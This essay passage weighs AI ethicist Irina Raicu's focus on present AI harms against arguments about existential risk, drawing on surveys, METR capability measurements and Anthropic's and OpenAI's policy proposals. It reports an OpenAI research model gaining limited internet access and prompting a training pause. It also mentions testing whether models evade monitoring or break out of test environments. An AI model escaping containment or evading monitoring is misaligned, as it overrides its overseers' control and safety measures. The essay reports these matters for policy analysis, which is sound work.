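Brian Green, the third author and the Markkula Center's director of technology ethics, has been more explicit about AI. In undated remarks in TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, he said there was at present no clear way for AI to develop a will of its own and attack humanity. He thought people were far more likely to use AI for existentially dangerous purposes, such as deadlier biological weapons or nuclear weapons with hair-trigger controls. Raicu came closest to this in a Mercury News article, excerpted by the Markkula Center, in which the reporter paraphrased her as warning that criminals with generative AI might carry out catastrophic attacks on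 businesses and governments. Green also used the word "existential" very loosely, applying it to content that distracts people from important issues. His practical advice is close to Raicu's "both". He said that solving today's problems gives people practice for larger ones, and that problems they ignore now can grow.

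## Where Raicu's view and the case for existential risk part

Someone who fears that advanced AI could end humanity can still accept nearly everything Raicu says about loan programs, AI toys and invented answers. The disagreement is over priorities, and it depends on whether fear of extinction takes attention away from people AI is hurting now, how close the severe dangers are, and whether the same rules would help with both kinds of harm.

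### Does talk of existential risk distract from present harms?

Raicu hasn't made the distraction argument herself, but Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make it to medical ethicists in *AI and the falling sky*. They argue that extinction makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight and overlook harms already under way. They cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. A hospital could check for that fault today, but only if someone there knows about it.

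Jecker and colleagues also distrust many of the people giving the warnings. They see a conflict of interest when technology executives, who profit from AI, lead the ethical debate. They also find it inconsistent to halt AI development over existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections, which they assume are at least as likely to threaten humanity's survival. This argument is weaker than it looks, because neglect of nuclear weapons is a reason to do more about them. Jecker and colleagues reach a fairly mild conclusion, calling for a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns.

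Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, answered the distraction argument in the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). They argued that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that developers don't know how to make a system do exactly what they intend. For example, a health system wanted a program to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the program used past spending to estimate need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the program discriminated against them. A far more capable system with a slightly wrong objective could do far more damage.

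The other cause is competition without much accountability. Brauner and Chan mention the Dutch tax authority, which replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

This is a good argument that the two camps could work together, but it doesn't show that they do, or that a government official who spends a month on extinction risk will also find time for welfare software. Brauner and Chan concede that work on ongoing harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction.

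Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the dispute that concerns public opinion. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

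The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. People who had just read them still worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction.

In the second experiment, however, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The difference did not appear in the third and largest experiment. So a large effect on opinion looks unlikely, but a small one is harder to rule out.

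In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Gilardi said that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" A person can become more afraid of extinction and stay just as worried about biased hiring. But a foundation with ten million dollars to give away can't spend the same money on both problems, and a congressional committee has a limited number of days for hearings. Neither has to follow public opinion, and a survey taken minutes after someone reads five headlines can't measure how a year of lobbying affects a bill.

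The policy record from 2023 gives limited and mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction pushed present harms aside. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

People who want to warn the public about extinction may have a reason to talk more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns centered on existential risk have not produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is closer to daily life, such as jobs, mental health or unstable relationships, the last of which Raicu has talked about for years.

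### Are the severe risks still remote?

In 2023 Raicu said that some feared outcomes "might be far into the future or might never come to pass", but she gave no timetable. *Are AI existential risks real*, a commentary Brookings published in July 2025, makes one of the fuller arguments for treating the danger as distant. It argues that larger training runs are bringing smaller and smaller gains, and cites a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. It also says that recent progress has come mainly in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer.

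The commentary's boldest claim was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. The author concluded that there was "plenty of time" to work out how to control a superintelligent system, and that policymakers with limited resources should spend most of them on more urgent harms. The author did not dismiss existential risk, however, and said that developers would have to deal with it before they built such systems and that studying the misbehavior of present models might help them.

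That timetable now looks too slow. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held for another year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

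These numbers are noisy. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) noted that METR's estimate for one model was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The numbers also come largely from software tasks, and models have done less well at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

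Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, extrapolations of METR's chart give task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a serious objection to reading a date for superintelligence straight off the chart. It gives less support to the Brookings timetable, because a model can speed up research by doing many short research tasks.

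METR found signs of that at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

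There is also new evidence about control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, had reported an earlier pause in August. During the September pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It called full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power rely on, an "aspirational north star". In other words, developers do not yet know how to make a safety case for AI that meets the standard of those industries.

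Commentators draw different forecasts from this evidence. Mowshowitz puts progress several months ahead of "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI agents speed up AI research until systems far surpass people. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Naam thinks such forecasts are becoming less realistic. He finds that OpenAI's internal task lengths, measured at the 80 percent standard, grew much more slowly between June and October than "AI 2027" or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. In January Cotra guessed that time horizons would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but in March judged those software forecasts much too conservative.

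Very capable AI is now hard to call remote, so the first half of Raicu's sentence is weaker than it was in 2023. The second half has held up better. To wipe out humanity, such a system would also have to act against people's interests, escape or outlast attempts to stop it, and find a way to kill or disable everyone. Performance on long software tasks is evidence about ability but provides little evidence about these other conditions. OpenAI's pause shows that containment can fail, but also that a company could notice a failure and stop. There are no past extinctions by AI from which to estimate the odds, as Yudkowsky himself acknowledged in a passage that Jecker and colleagues quote.

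In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar discusses how to do ethics under this much uncertainty. He had co-written the 2023 reply that challenged the extinction statement's priorities. In the essay he defends looking ahead, but only as far as a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from present AI and institutions. Within that range, he asks what dangers and opportunities would follow if systems gained a particular ability, rather than trying to predict how everything will turn out. For instance, if AI agents could run errands across the internet, the large platforms that already control much of its traffic might gain still more power.

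Lazar's best example comes from AI ethics. He thinks discriminatory algorithms have done less damage than a reader of the research might have feared, and he credits researchers who warned about bias early and worked out how to reduce it. If he is right, much of what is now called work on present harms began as work on future ones. Raicu reasons similarly when she wants old data sets deleted before anyone misuses them.

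Lazar also criticizes some existential-risk theory for treating the outcome as fixed by the technology, whatever the society around it does. But in April 2025 he saw a "non-trivial prospect" of truly transformative AI within a decade, and he thought people knew enough to start preparing. He says whether this distracts from current harms is an empirical question that armchair argument is unlikely to settle.

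### Do the two concerns need different remedies?

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot that runs on a leading AI lab's model. A 15-year-old talks to it every night for months. It agrees with whatever she says, and when she becomes distressed it makes things worse, as parents have alleged in lawsuits over real chatbots. Some rules that might have protected her would also reduce severe risks, but other rules that reduce severe risks would have done nothing for her.

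| Measure | What it does for the teenager | What it does about severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Testers pose as distressed teenagers and study the replies | Testers check whether a model evades monitoring or helps someone build a weapon |
| Incident reporting | A regulator learns of the case and warns other companies | Laboratories learn from one another's containment failures |
| Liability | Her family can seek damages, so the company has a reason to fix the product | Companies have a reason to be careful, but no court could make good the worst losses |
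| Limits on training | Very little, because the existing model can already hurt her | Safety work gets time to catch up with new abilities |
| Containment | Nothing, because the company sells the chatbot to the public | A model that researchers are still testing stays off the internet |

The first three measures serve both concerns but require different work for each. Studying what six months of flattery does to a teenager takes a child psychologist and plenty of time, while testing whether an unreleased model can break out of its test environment takes security engineers and access to the laboratory. The timing also differs, because the chatbot can't hurt a customer before its release, but a dangerous model might do damage inside the company building it. A law that required testing only before public release wouldn't cover that earlier risk.

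The short disclosures that Raicu wants from companies also belong with the shared measures. She came closest to the last two rows in 2019, when she supported OpenAI's decision to hold back a text generator. Some rules help only the teenager, such as age checks or a ban on charging her for more affectionate messages.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made proposals that cover most of what is in the table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he called for companies to slow how fast they make models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced development. He rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly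 because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The first three elements could help the teenager if lawmakers required the tests to cover harms like hers. The last two address severe risk. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work is useful for preventing someone from stealing a model or losing control of it, but it doesn't change what a chatbot says to a lonely 15-year-old.

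Amodei and Raicu do share a concern about federal law, though Raicu's was about a privacy law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. One objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation had already drawn that accusation. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford auditors and compliance lawyers much more easily than a start-up can, and rules that slow everyone down may help whoever is already ahead. Anthropic's redactions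 in METR's assessment add to the problem, since an evaluator inside a laboratory is less useful to the public if the laboratory decides what the public may read.

But the speed limit would also bind Anthropic, and might hurt it more than most companies, because a company with a very strong model gives up more by not using it. A rule can also be useful even if its supporters benefit from it. Carmakers may like a crash-test requirement because it keeps out cheap competitors, but it still helps more passengers survive crashes. It matters more who sets the thresholds, who picks the evaluators and who may publish their findings. If Anthropic controlled all of that, the accusation would be hard to answer.

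Another objection is closer to Raicu's concerns. Amodei's plan is for frontier AI, the most capable current models, but a toy maker can put an older model in a teddy bear. Congress may soon have to decide how much of this to address. Legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January. A bill that covered only frontier laboratories could pass with all five of Amodei's elements and still allow the teddy bear to be sold.
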